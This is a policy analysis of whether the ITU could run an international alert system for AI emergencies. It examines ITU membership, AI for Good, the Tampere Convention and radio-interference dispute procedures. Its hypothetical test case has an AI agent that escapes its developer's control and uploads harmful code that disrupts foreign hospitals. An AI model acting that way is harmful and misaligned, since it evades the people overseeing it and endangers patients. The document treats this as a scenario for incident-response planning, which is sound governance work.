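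A company's home government also controls whether it can join. Under the procedure in ITU's *Your Gateway to Shaping the Future of Global Radio Spectrum Management*, the ITU sends each application to the applicant's home country and issues an invoice only after that country approves. Approval can take a while. At the end of 2025, seven applications to the Development Sector were waiting on governments (ITU, 2026). One was from Tornet, an Iraqi company that the July 2026 notice listed as a new member. The US government could keep OpenAI out by withholding approval, and China's could do the same to DeepSeek.

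Company membership would matter more for drafting the forms, severity levels and contact procedures than for the alerts themselves. A sensible alert desk would take a report from anyone, member or not, but a developer is more likely to follow a procedure that its own engineers helped to write.

### Which AI companies belong

The ITU publishes lists of its bigger company members. "Platinum" members belong to all three Sectors and "Gold" members to two, or pay the equivalent in fees. Some developers have a looser tie through the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of executives, politicians and UN agency heads that the ITU helped launch in July 2026. The table combines the ITU's *Platinum Sector Members* (August 2026), its *Gold Sector Members* (March 2026), and the 44 founding commissioners listed in Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026).

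| Company | ITU list | Seat on the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Platinum | Yes |
| Microsoft | Platinum | Yes |
| Huawei | Platinum | No |
| Google | Gold | Yes |
| Meta | Gold | No |
| Anthropic | Neither | Yes |
| Nvidia | Neither | Yes |
| Cohere | Neither | Yes |
| OpenAI | Neither | No |
| xAI | Neither, though Elon Musk's SpaceX is Gold | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot | Neither | No |

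The lists leave out companies that belong to a single Sector, so "neither" doesn't prove that a company is outside the ITU. OpenAI and Anthropic probably are outside it, since neither appears among the companies that joined the Development Sector in 2025 or in the membership notices of March and July 2026. It is less clear whether the Chinese developers are members, because Chinese technology bodies have been joining steadily. The March notice includes the phone maker Xiaomi and the cloud company UCloud, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence joined as an academic member in 2025.

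The ITU's membership covers cloud companies well but specialist AI laboratories poorly. The cloud companies are useful because Amazon, Microsoft and Google run many of the computers that harmful code would infect, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which operates one of the largest public software repositories. In the test case, a member company might have to delete the component. But the developer has to make the first call, and OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the most likely callers.

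Companies that pay the fee don't necessarily take part, either. Apple and Nokia's American arm were the only US industrial members at the January meeting, with two people each, while Huawei had six. But this was only one meeting, about how to organise standards work, and a busy AI company could reasonably skip it.

The ITU's members also include the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association of teams that handle cyber incidents. FIRST may be more useful to an alert system than another technology company would be, because its teams are used to urgent messages from strangers.

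### AI for Good

The ITU has run AI for Good since 2017, now with more than 50 UN partners. The ITU counted over 11,000 participants from 169 countries at its Geneva summit in 2025. *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (ITU, 2026) reports over 12,000 from 177 countries in 2026. Both totals include a second event held alongside the summit, on the follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society, so fewer people came for AI. Between summits, AI for Good runs webinars almost daily and a networking platform with more than 55,000 members.

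Most of this is about spreading useful applications of AI, such as tools for farmers and competitions for start-ups. But the 2026 summit also produced a new ITU group on AI agents, which is more relevant to emergencies. The group is meant to work on digital identity for agents and on keeping their behaviour trustworthy and accountable. A standard way to identify an agent would help responders in the test case work out whose agent uploaded the code.

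The AI for Good Global Commission looks like the more direct route to the laboratories. Its members include Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, and Bogdan-Martin, its vice-chair, could presumably phone any of them. But it meets once a year, and its members are senior figures who wouldn't normally handle an incident themselves. According to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), the group is unlikely to agree on concrete goals and is most likely to succeed at getting AI to people who lack internet access.

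The Commission includes presidents or ministers from eight countries: Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore and Togo. None of these is a leading AI power, so the Commission doesn't bring the ITU closer to the US or Chinese government.

### Whose summit is it?

Critics say that AI for Good serves the industry it ought to scrutinise. In July 2025, a dispute arose over a keynote at its summit by Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin. Goudarzi (2025) reported in *AI for good, with caveats* that the organisers demanded cuts hours before Birhane was due on stage. The disputed material included company logos and a reference to Meta, a paying member of the ITU. Birhane later wrote that the episode should make it clear "that the summit is only good for the industry".

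The ITU replied that all speakers are "welcome to share their personal viewpoints" about technology's role in society. Coda Story, which published Birhane's account, reported that the ITU did not deny demanding the cuts.

A year later, civil society groups complained in an open letter that the new Commission had no place for them. ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* argues that state and corporate perspectives alone cannot shape AI governance, though it also credits the ITU with a good record of including others. The membership list supports the complaint. Of the 44 founding commissioners, 27 come from companies or investment firms, 14 come from governments and intergovernmental bodies, and one of the remaining three represents the mobile phone industry. In its defence, the ITU says generally that it builds both summer events on broad consultation. It says specifically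 that civil society helps to shape the programme of the information-society forum, but that doesn't answer a complaint about who sits on the Commission.

For an alert system, closeness to industry is partly an advantage, because developers are more likely to call people they know and like. But it could also delay a warning, since the host may have to tell 194 governments that a particular company's agent is operating out of control in their hospitals. If organisers were nervous about logos on a slide, they might be slow to approve that message. A dispute over a speech is weak evidence of how an emergency desk would behave, however, because the desk would have different staff and, hopefully, written rules. Those rules should keep anyone who raises money or recruits speakers from companies out of the decision to name one.

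### The UN's AI secretariat

The ITU also does much of the organising for the UN's newer AI bodies. The General Assembly created two of them in Resolution 79/325. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports on the evidence each year. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists its co-chairs as Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist.

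The ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies share a secretariat that serves both bodies. The ITU helped select the Panel's members and is supporting its working groups. The ITU and UNESCO also lead the inter-agency working group on AI, which coordinates more than 60 UN bodies.

This puts the ITU in regular contact with nearly everybody who would have to agree to an alert system. The New York meeting would be an obvious place for a government to propose one, and ITU staff would help prepare the agenda. But a secretariat that books rooms, collects submissions and drafts papers doesn't acquire the powers of the body it serves, and neither the Dialogue nor the Panel is responsible for handling live incidents. The ITU also shares the work with two other UN offices, either of which could cite the same experience if it bid to host alerts.

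### From meetings to alerts

Bringing 177 countries to a summit in Geneva does not show that an organisation can also warn them in an emergency, because the two jobs have little in common. Countries know the date of a summit months ahead, and little harm follows if one country's delegate is absent. An alert comes without notice and fails in any country where nobody reads it.

Besides a secure channel, an alert system needs practical arrangements with its members. Each government has to name a duty officer and a deputy who can be reached by phone at weekends, and tell the host when either changes jobs. Developers need a legal duty to report, or at least a standing promise to do so. Everyone involved also needs to practise responding to alerts. ITU membership doesn't automatically provide any of this, and AI for Good, which has run for nearly a decade, wasn't designed to. The Medicare case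 showed that goodwill is no substitute for these arrangements.

The ITU could, however, ask governments for an emergency contact. It already tracks changes of minister in its monthly notices, and it could write to the same governments next week at almost no cost. It could also ask its company members, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not members. Some governments would ignore the letter, and others would name the minister again. The ITU could then call every number on a Sunday night and count how many people answered, which would be far better evidence of its reach than attendance at a summit.

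## How has the Tampere Convention on emergency telecommunications worked in practice?

Governments have already agreed on contact points and standing terms for one kind of emergency, the loss of communications after a disaster. The *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication Resources for Disaster Mitigation* is meant to get satellite phones, radios and the people who operate them across borders quickly. States adopted it in Tampere, Finland, on 18 June 1998, and it came into force on 8 January 2005.

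The ITU promotes the treaty but does not run it. The UN Emergency Relief Coordinator, the UN's most senior humanitarian official, serves as "operational coordinator", passing on requests and keeping the lists of contacts. The ITU gives that office technical support. According to ITU's *Annotated Text of Selected Articles of the Tampere Convention* (2007), early drafts also provided for a "technical coordinator", possibly the ITU, but the ITU did not support the idea. It took that position in the 1990s, well before it took on its role in Early Warnings for All, so this is weak evidence of what the ITU would accept now.

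### From request to withdrawal

A government that needs help tells another party or the coordinator what kind and how much. The coordinator must immediately circulate any request it receives. Each government that receives a request must promptly say whether it will help, on what conditions and at what cost. Only a state can request help, though companies and aid agencies can also offer it.

Nobody may provide assistance without the requesting state's consent. That state can turn down any part of an offer, and it directs the work on its own territory. Either side can end the arrangement at any time by written notice. A helper can charge for its services only if both sides have agreed the terms in writing.

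In return, the requesting state protects the foreign staff it has accepted. They are immune from arrest and legal process for acts directly related to the assistance, they pay no taxes or duties on that assistance, and the state may not seize their equipment. The *Annotated Text* describes the Convention as the first treaty to define such privileges for people who do not represent a state. This was an advance because charities and companies own much of the useful equipment.

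The last step is to lift the barriers that keep equipment out, such as import restrictions, operating licences, limits on radio frequencies and administrative delays. A party can clear equipment in advance, accept another country's licence or suspend a rule for the duration of the emergency. Logistics Cluster's *Information and Communication Technology (ICT)*, a guide for relief workers, says that a party that has declared an emergency and accepted UN help cannot then impede the equipment. But the treaty requires parties to reduce barriers only "when possible, and in conformity with their national law", and to grant the immunities only to the extent that national law permits. A customs officer whose law requires a licence could probably hold a crate of phones without putting the country in breach of the treaty.

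The Convention defines a disaster broadly enough to include some AI emergencies. The definition covers any serious disruption of society that poses a significant, widespread threat to life, health, property or the environment, including one caused by "human activity". If the harmful code in the test case disabled Kenya's phone networks, Kenya could ask for satellite phones and engineers under the Convention as it stands.

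### Who has joined

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication resources for Disaster Mitigation* lists 50 parties, about a quarter of the ITU's membership. Britain, France, Canada and India are among them. The United States and Germany signed in 1998 and Russia in 2002, but none has ratified. China and Japan are not on the list. The treaty therefore does not bind the United States or China, the two main AI powers.

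The Tampere Convention has almost stopped gaining parties. It had 37 when the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation (IFRC) surveyed disaster law in *Law and legal issues in international disaster response* (2007), and only Cabo Verde and Saudi Arabia have joined since 2014. ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference has urged Member States to join, through a resolution, for more than twenty years, and ITU's *How to become a party or be bound by the Tampere Convention* (2025) includes a model document for a head of state to sign. But many governments need their parliament's approval first, and a treaty on emergency telecommunications is seldom a priority in a year without a disaster.

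### How often governments invoke it

Nobody seems to publish a count of formal requests under the Convention. The UN Emergency Relief Coordinator should have one, since a party that asks another directly for help must inform the coordinator as soon as possible. Some parties, however, may have no way to make a formal request. The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *Tampere Convention* (2022), a set of slides, lists the "absence of activation process" among the treaty's problems, meaning that some governments have ratified it without settling who may invoke it or how.

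The ITU reports what it sends. The table compares ITU deployments from October 2022 to July 2024 with the list of parties to the convention. The terminals are portable units that connect to the internet by satellite.

| Disaster | Country | Party to the Convention | Equipment from the ITU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Julia, October 2022 | Nicaragua | Yes | 10 phones, 10 terminals |
| Cyclone Freddy, March 2023 | Malawi | No | 25 phones |
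| Cyclone Freddy, March 2023 | Mozambique | No | 10 phones |
| Mount Bagana eruption, August 2023 | Papua New Guinea | No | 10 phones, 5 terminals |
| Hurricane Beryl, July 2024 | Jamaica | No | 7 phones |
| Hurricane Beryl, July 2024 | Grenada | No | 5 phones |
| Hurricane Beryl, July 2024 | St Vincent and the Grenadines | Yes | 4 phones, 4 terminals |

That comes to only 71 phones and 19 terminals for seven countries, five of which had never joined the treaty. Ten phones can connect a disaster agency's headquarters with its field teams, which matters a great deal in the first days, but they can't reconnect a population. Hurricane Beryl is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because it hit one party to the treaty and two non-parties in the same week. The ITU helped all three and did not mention any difference in the terms.

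### How fast the equipment arrives

The ITU says that it deploys equipment within the first 24 to 48 hours, on request, but its announcements suggest that this can take longer when measured from the start of the disaster. Hurricane Julia reached Nicaragua on 9 October 2022, and the ITU was still announcing the shipment of phones on 21 October. According to the ITU, the mission that followed was the first for its roster of staff volunteers, two of whom carried the equipment and trained local teams to use it. On 17 March 2023, several days after Freddy struck Malawi, Cosmas Zavazava, the director of the ITU's development bureau, presented the 25 phones to Malawi's diplomatic mission in Geneva, so they still had to travel to Malawi. The delays may have occurred because the governments asked late.

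A year later the ITU moved its stocks closer to likely disasters. In *Pre-positioning of ITU's satellite equipment for disaster response* (2024), Zavazava told governments that requests were rising and that the ITU would now keep equipment in Harare, Bridgetown and a Dubai warehouse belonging to the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, with a reserve in Geneva. Beryl reached the Caribbean less than four months after the letter. The ITU's account gives no delivery dates for Beryl, so it is hard to say how much time the Bridgetown store saved.

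Tonga is a better example of what preparation can do. In January 2022 an underwater eruption broke the main cable linking the country to the rest of the world. The ITU provided satellite phones, arranged satellite capacity, and used equipment that was already in Tonga from an earlier project. Tonga is a party to the Convention, but that equipment didn't have to clear customs because it was already in the country.

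### Hurricane Melissa

The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster does much of the larger-scale work. It is a network of organisations, led by the UN's World Food Programme (WFP), that provides shared communications for relief workers. It took part in more than 40 operations between 2005 and mid-2022.

The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster recently responded to Hurricane Melissa, which made landfall in Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as the strongest storm in the country's history. According to the cluster's *ETC Situation Report #02* (2025), Jamaica's disaster office led the response with help from the Caribbean's regional disaster agency. On the day of landfall, the ITU switched on its Disaster Connectivity Map, which tracks internet outages in near real time. The cluster put teams from Ericsson and Cisco on standby on 31 October, and its global coordinator reached Kingston on 2 November. By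 3 November the WFP had provided one satellite internet device, to a ministry in the badly damaged town of Santa Cruz. It expected to need $780,000 for the first three months.

The operation then grew quickly, reaching 65 connected sites that served over 24,400 residents and relief workers by 2 December, according to the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *Caribbean* page. The cluster announced in *ETS concludes Jamaica response* that it closed its operation on 22 December, once national services were largely back. The situation report credits the ITU with the map but does not mention any ITU phones.

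Jamaica is not a party to the Convention, so it had to rely on its own laws to let relief supplies in. Jamaica's Ministry of Finance and the Public Service's *Clarification on Customs Relief Measures for Hurricane Melissa Recovery* (2025), issued three days after landfall, announced relief from import duty and consumption tax on these supplies. The declaration form from the Jamaica Customs Agency (2025) cites the Disaster Risk Management Act and an item in the customs tariff as the legal basis, and mentions no treaty. The government also released radio spectrum for satellite internet. Within a week, Jamaica had done much of what parties to the Convention agree to do.

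Problems continued after equipment entered the country. The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *Regional ETC Overview and Partner Coordination* (2026) lists piecemeal arrival of equipment, power shortages, closed airports and waits for security clearance. Deployments of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, complicated distribution. Two weeks after the storm, when the phone company Digicel had restored only 57 per cent of its mobile network, a Jamaican minister called the donated kits critical, the Jamaica Observer (2025) reported. The harder job was matching each kit to a place that needed it. The IFRC had described the same pattern across disaster relief in 2007, when it wrote that the right aid is often "quite literally trapped behind the wrong aid".

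### Why governments accept help without the treaty

Jamaica's case suggests the simplest reason is that a government doesn't need a treaty to suspend its own rules. Those who send help don't require one either. The ITU sends phones to any Member State that asks, and the cluster works wherever the government wants it.

Many of the people who arrive are also already legally protected. Older UN conventions give UN staff immunities, which the Tampere Convention leaves unchanged. The cluster's coordinator in Kingston, a WFP employee, would have gained little if Jamaica had been a party to the treaty. It adds more protection for charities and companies, which don't have UN immunities.

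Joining the treaty may change little at airport customs. An ITU training course warns that customs and telecommunication officials cannot apply it unless national law instructs and authorises them to, and the cluster's slides add that customs staff often haven't heard of it. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, hundreds of containers of relief goods were stranded in customs in Sri Lanka and Indonesia, according to the IFRC. The Convention came into force 13 days after the tsunami, with Sri Lanka among the original parties, but the goods the IFRC names are tents, blankets, body bags and food, which a telecommunications treaty doesn't cover. The case is therefore not a fair test of the Convention, though it does show that customs can hold up relief even when the government is trying to help.

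The treaty still has some use. It gives a country with no equivalent of Jamaica's disaster law a ready-made list of rules to suspend, and it gives a small aid group carrying radios some protection from arrest. But the slides, which were written to persuade governments to join, don't name any disaster in which the Convention was decisive.

### What AI alerts could borrow

The list of contacts is probably the most useful part to copy. Each party must name the authority that can request, offer, accept and end assistance, and the coordinator circulates the names. This list is better than a general directory of ministers because it identifies who has the power to act. An AI version would also need telephone numbers that somebody answers at night, which the Convention doesn't require.

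The drafters also wanted an inventory of equipment. Britain worried about the resources needed to maintain one, and other delegates doubted that governments could make private owners disclose what they held. According to the *Annotated Text*, the UN had tried repeatedly to include such information in its register and still hadn't finished by 2007. Experts suggested keeping the contacts and giving up on the inventory. A register of every country's AI specialists and forensic tools would probably remain unfinished too.

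Legal terms agreed in advance would also be useful in an AI emergency. In the test case, the developer's engineers might have to work on a foreign hospital's computers to remove the code. Without an agreement, lawyers could spend the whole weekend on who pays and who is liable if a machine fails. But unlike someone who lends satellite phones after a hurricane, the developer may have caused the emergency it is offering to fix. Governments could reasonably give it immunity for the clean-up but not for the original release. The Convention makes roughly this distinction, because it protects only acts "specifically and directly related" to the assistance.

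The connectivity map may be the closest part of the ITU's disaster work to an alert service. It provides information, so it needs no aircraft or customs clearance, and it was running in the Caribbean on the first day, though forecasters had been tracking Melissa for days and an AI emergency might not give that much warning. If an AI agent brought down networks in several countries, the map could show where, but not why. The agreement at PP-26 in Doha gives the ITU a new reason to develop this work. Alongside disaster systems for all hazards, Gibson lists "identifying urgent connectivity needs for humanitarian assistance" in affected areas, which is nearly what the map already does. But that task concerns help after the damage, as the Convention mostly does.

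### What would not carry over

Help under the Convention starts with a request from the affected country, and this requirement is the part least suited to AI emergencies. Everyone can see a hurricane, and the country it hits usually wants help. In an AI emergency, the first to know may be a developer or its home government, and if either keeps quiet, a country threatened by harmful code may not know to request help.

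The Convention does not require any party to warn its neighbours of a danger on its own territory. It mentions sharing information about hazards, but only as one of the things that cooperation "may include". Its rule of consent is sensible for aid, because a government that refuses satellite phones hurts mainly its own people. An alert system that copied the rule would do harm, because it would let a government block a warning that people in other countries need.

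Other treaties do impose a duty to warn. The IFRC's survey includes a 1990 convention on oil pollution, under which parties must inform others of discharges that might affect them. It also covers the International Health Regulations, which were revised in 2005 to let the WHO gather reports from non-state sources and question the government concerned. In some circumstances, the WHO can then share what it learns without that government's consent. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted one treaty on assistance in a nuclear accident and another on early notification. Tampere resembles the assistance treaty, but an AI alert system would need something more like the notification treaty.

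Jamaica's case is weak evidence that AI alerts could work without binding rules. Disaster aid works informally because the country receiving it benefits at once and the donor gets some credit. A developer or government that reports its own accident gets blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, so voluntary reporting is likely to break down sooner.

The Convention's drafters limited it to "disasters" because they thought that extending it to armed conflict might put governments off. An AI alert system could not easily avoid this political problem, because in the first hours nobody may know whether an agent has escaped its developer's control or is carrying out an attack for a government. A host that had to rule out an attack before sending a warning would usually send it too late.

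A new treaty could deal with all this, but the Tampere precedent is discouraging. The Convention took 14 years from the first conference in 1991 to enter into force, even though it required very little of countries. It entered into force only because the negotiators set the threshold at 30 countries. Some delegations had wanted to require half of the UN's or the ITU's members, and the Convention, which has 50 parties, still would not be in force under that rule.

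## Is the ITU's handling of radio interference a model for reporting AI incidents?

The ITU's process for handling radio interference starts when one country complains about another. This is closer to what an AI alert system would have to handle than the request for help that starts the process under the Tampere Convention. The Radio Regulations date from 1906, so there is a long record of how governments respond to these complaints. That record suggests that a country usually stops the interference if it has little to lose by stopping, and that the ITU can do almost nothing if the country has a lot to lose.

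### The procedure, step by step

Article 45 of the ITU Constitution requires all radio stations, "whatever their purpose", to avoid causing harmful interference to other countries' services. Interference with an ordinary service counts as harmful if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts the signal. The threshold is lower for navigation and other safety services, which the interference need only endanger.

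ITU (2016) explains the steps that follow under Article 15 of the Radio Regulations. The affected country first works out where the signal comes from. It can ask other countries for help, since bearings taken from monitoring stations in different places cross at the transmitter. It then sends a standard form, the Appendix 10 report, to the government responsible for the interfering station. The report's main contents include the location of the source, the date and time, the frequency and the measured signal strength, according to Jalayerian's *Harmful Interference to Terrestrial Services (HITS)* (2022).

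The two governments then try to settle the matter directly, unless both agree to let the operators of the two stations try first. Under the rules, it is "essential" that everyone show the utmost goodwill.

If this fails, the affected country can ask the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau for help. The Bureau checks which of the two stations has the better right to the frequency, investigates the cause, and sends both governments its findings and recommendations. If the governments still don't settle, the Bureau takes the case to the Radio Regulations Board.

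The Member States elect the Board's 12 members as individual experts. They do not represent their governments and must stay out of decisions about their own countries. Alexander reports that the United States and China won seats in the November 2026 elections and Russia did not. The Board can approve recommendations, which the Bureau sends to the governments, "inviting" them to comply. The Board returns to unresolved cases at later meetings, sometimes for years.

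Under the ITU's radio rules, a government that detects a serious breach can report it to the government responsible, even if its own country wasn't harmed. The responsible government must then establish the facts and act. A system for reporting AI incidents would benefit from the same rule, because a research institute in Japan might notice a dangerous agent before any of the countries the agent had harmed.

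### Safety signals and the online tool

Stricter rules, quoted in ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service (RNSS)*, apply to distress calls, air traffic and other safety signals. Transmissions on these frequencies "require absolute international protection", and governments undertake to act immediately when they learn of interference. Governments must also investigate promptly and reply "in a timely manner". Neither rule sets a deadline in hours, so a government that takes three weeks can still dispute what "promptly" means.

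For satellite cases, governments can file reports online through the ITU's Satellite Interference Reporting and Resolution System. The system makes reports easier to send and track, but it can't force the other government to answer. In its *Submission from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania concerning interference to RNSS services*, the Estonian regulator, Tarbijakaitse ja Tehnilise Järelevalve Amet, referred the Bureau to a Lithuanian complaint in the system. Lithuania had repeatedly tried to contact Russia and received no reply.

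### What happens to a country that does nothing

The ITU has no penalties for harmful interference. The Board's main sanction is to publish a case on its website, which a Plenipotentiary resolution allows. It does this sparingly. When Jordan asked it to do so in a 2024 dispute with Israel, the Board called the request premature.

The Radio Regulations Board has power over the register of satellite frequencies. ITU's *Summary of Decisions of 102nd Meeting of the RRB* (2026) reports that, at its session of 29 June to 3 July, the Board cancelled the frequency rights of a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, because China had not shown that the network was still in use and had ignored two reminders. A country can therefore lose its rights to an unused frequency if it does not respond to the ITU, but it faces no penalty for jamming its neighbours and ignoring their letters.

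Italy shows that friendly governments can also cause this problem. Its FM radio stations have interfered with those of neighbouring countries for many years, and at the same session the Board expressed deep disappointment at the complete lack of progress. The European Commission, which can take Italy to court, has opened its own proceedings. Italy sent the Commission a plan for dealing with the interference but gave the Board none of the details it had requested. Even friendly governments may well treat an AI reporting system without penalties the same way, unless a national regulator or the EU backs it.

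### Satellite broadcasts: Iran

Between 2009 and 2012, jammers repeatedly disrupted Persian-language programmes from the BBC and other foreign broadcasters on satellites owned by the French operator Eutelsat. Eutelsat and European governments traced the signals to Iran. France took the case to the ITU, and in March 2010 the Board urged Iran to find the source and eliminate it as a matter of the highest priority. The jamming continued, and broadcasters were still complaining about it in late 2012.

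During the dispute, governments revised the rule on infringements. The 2012 text specifically mentions harmful interference and false or unnecessary signals, but it still makes the accused government responsible for investigating itself.

Iran has since become a complainant. At every meeting since March 2023, the Board has discussed Starlink terminals operating in Iran without permission. The complaint concerns unauthorised service, so it didn't come through the interference procedure. It may still be the Board's most useful example for AI, because the remedy depends on an American company switching off its own product in another country.

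The ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) record that in March the Board found Starlink could locate the terminals and disable them remotely. Norway, which had registered the satellite system with the ITU, did not reply this time, and the Board concluded that Norway was breaking the rules. The United States, which had registered part of the system, replied that the Board was exceeding its mandate. Iran wanted the Board to suspend the satellites' frequency rights, but the Board said it had no authority to do this. One member said the Board had exhausted its tools. Mario Maniewicz, the Bureau's director, advised the members to keep calling on governments to comply, even if this seemed repetitive or futile. By the next meeting, neither Norway nor the United States had answered.

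In the test case, the developer might likewise be able to shut down its agent within minutes, and its home government might refuse to ask it to. A board of respected experts couldn't get the Starlink terminals switched off in three years, so an AI desk in Geneva is unlikely to get an agent shut down over a weekend. But Starlink is a politically loaded example. The American reply also raised the protests in Iran and the country's internet shutdown, and many people would be relieved that the Board couldn't turn off the terminals.

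Some governments would bring similar complaints to an AI incident-reporting system, for example about a foreign chatbot that discusses banned subjects. When Iran complained about the programmes of the broadcaster Iran International, the Board sensibly replied that content was outside its mandate.

### Satellite broadcasts: Russia

In 2024 Ukraine, France, Sweden, the Netherlands and Luxembourg complained to the ITU about interference with their satellites, which they traced to Russia. Because of the interference, some viewers of a children's channel saw images of the war in Ukraine. That summer the ITU's Radio Regulations Board called on Russia to stop the interference and investigate it. By March 2026 the case no longer had its own item on the Board's agenda, though that alone doesn't show that the interference had ended.

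Russia also uses the procedure. It told the Board that signals from Ukraine had disrupted television, radio and civilian communications on its Yamal-402 satellite since January 2025. In July 2026 the Board urged Ukraine to comply with the same rules it had cited against Russia, and told the Bureau to invite Ukraine to investigate. This even-handedness is probably why countries at war with each other still report interference. A host for AI alerts would also need to be even-handed, and would have to accept that an aggressor can file a valid complaint.

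### Satellite navigation

Aircraft, ships and phone networks rely on GPS and similar satellite systems for position and time. Jammers drown out the signals, while spoofers send false ones that can make a ship's receiver show the wrong position. The Board has dealt with two long disputes over such interference, with very different results.

The first began when Jordan complained in 2024 about interference from west of its borders. Israel said it was willing to investigate, but by March 2025 it had found no source that matched the complaints from Jordan and Egypt. The Bureau then brought Israel together with both countries on 10 July 2025. After those meetings, Israel promised to transmit only when there was an imminent and verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. There had been no new complaints when the Board met in November, and it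 considered the cases resolved.

This is the Board's best recent result, and it came from a meeting that ITU staff arranged. Israel gave up little by agreeing, because it kept the right to jam. The complainants got fewer and shorter disruptions, which is most of what matters to an airline.

The second dispute, between Russia and its Baltic neighbours, has got worse. In March 2025 the Board noted that measurements had traced the interference to Russian territory and urged Russia to act. In July 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania reported that the interference had spread. Russia had sent some of them no answer and others only an acknowledgement. The Board concluded that Russia was jamming deliberately to protect its infrastructure, and added that a war between two nations could not justify endangering lives in other countries. In November it again urged Russia to act.

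By March 2026 the interference was also affecting ground-level receivers and mobile phone networks. In some areas, half of it was spoofing. At an online meeting on 12 March, with the Bureau present, Russia told Lithuania that the signals protected nuclear power stations and other sites from external threats that used satellite navigation. Russia said any improvement would need talks between its ministries, which would probably take three to six months. At the Board's summer session, less than four months later, Lithuania reported that the jamming and spoofing continued and that Russia had not answered its reports. The Board again urged Russia to prevent the interference and told the Bureau to help arrange another meeting.

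EU member governments support strengthening the ITU's capacity to help countries prevent, detect and resolve interference with satellite navigation, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), which ministers approved on 8 June. They ask for technical expertise and assistance, and do not mention penalties. More expertise would help countries that can't trace a signal themselves. It would do less for Lithuania, where, the Bureau's staff told the Board, nobody disputes the source of the interference.

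### How far the comparison with AI holds

Radio interference is relatively easy to report because engineers can measure it, the transmitter has a location, and the victim notices when a service stops working.

Even so, governments disagree about the facts. Britain told the Board that interference from China was affecting BBC short-wave broadcasts on 15,295 kHz. China said it had picked up only the BBC's own signal, which it traced to Madagascar and Oman. Both could have been right, since they had listened at different times. Britain wanted independent monitoring, but the Bureau's staff said this requires at least three stations listening at exactly the same times for three weeks. An earlier campaign, in 2021, had identified interference on about 70 per cent of the frequencies it monitored. The dispute ended when Britain began monitoring every day from 26 March 2026 and found no interference.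 The Board thanked both governments, and nobody established who or what had caused the problem. Leaving the cause unknown is tolerable for a radio programme, but after an AI incident it would mean the fault was never fixed.

An AI incident is harder to prove from outside than radio interference. In the test case, a hospital would see that its computers had failed, and its technicians might find the component responsible. But the records of what the agent did, and why, would be on the developer's servers, and monitoring stations in other countries could not reconstruct them.

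It is also harder to decide which government should receive a complaint about an AI agent. An agent might run in an Irish data centre for a Brazilian customer on a model from a Californian company. Under the Radio Regulations, a complaint goes to the government with jurisdiction over the transmitter, but an AI treaty would have to specify whether the Irish, Brazilian or US government receives it. The developer's home government seems the best choice because it is most able to make the company act, and the other two should get a copy.

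The biggest difference, as with disaster aid, is that the victim of radio interference notices it and complains, while an AI company may know about an incident before the victim does. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the breach four weeks before it wrote to anyone in Australia, so a procedure that depended on an Australian complaint could not have started during those weeks. The radio rules require a government to act on infringements it knows about, but the procedure doesn't rely on transmitter operators to report themselves. A reporting system for AI incidents would, above all, need to require operators to do so.

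Radio interference usually ends when someone turns off the transmitter, but harmful code stays on the machines that installed it, and nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. A government that receives an AI complaint therefore has to help find the copies as well as stop the source, and other countries need to hear about them at once. The interference procedure was designed for disputes between two governments, so it has no step for warning other members. The Bureau's public page on navigation jamming provides some warning, but the Board only asked for it in March 2025, after months of complaints.

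Several parts of the procedure are still worth copying. Recipients must acknowledge a report by the quickest means available, a duty that would have revealed within a day that the email to Services Australia was unread. The procedure also sets a lower threshold for safety services, so under a similar rule a threat to a hospital network would count before anyone had been hurt. Finally, the Bureau is a neutral office that can call a meeting, which evidently helped Israel and its neighbours.

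A standard form for AI incidents could include the component's name and version, the account that uploaded it, when somebody first saw it, which systems it affects and how to remove it. But a detailed form lets a reluctant government argue over missing details. China answered Britain's complaint by asking for audio recordings, spectrum diagrams and details of the monitoring station, and the Board invited Britain to supply more information. The radio rules call for full particulars only "where possible". An AI form should go further and require the recipient to start investigating with whatever information the sender has.

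France's complaint against Iraq shows how little the formal procedure can matter. In early 2026, somebody in Iraq was pirating spare capacity on a French-registered satellite and interfering with legitimate signals next to it. France traced the source and wrote to Iraq, which never replied. France then asked the Board for help, but Iraq acted and the interference stopped on 27 February, nearly a month before the Board met. Most governments have no reason to protect a pirate. If AI emergencies come mainly from criminals and careless companies, a complaints procedure might work better than the Russian case suggests.

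### The military exemption

Under Article 48 of the ITU Constitution, Member States "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". The article still requires military stations to follow the rules on preventing harmful interference and helping in cases of distress "so far as possible", but the Constitution does not specify who decides what is possible. Military stations that also carry public communications must in general follow the ordinary rules for that service.

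Russia relied on Article 48 at the March 2026 meeting with Lithuania, saying that military installations might be causing the interference. Lithuania cited the article's second paragraph in reply. The Board did not mention Article 48 in its decision that month. It told Russia to comply with the articles on harmful interference and false signals, which suggests that it did not accept the exemption as an excuse. But without penalties, the legal argument made little practical difference.

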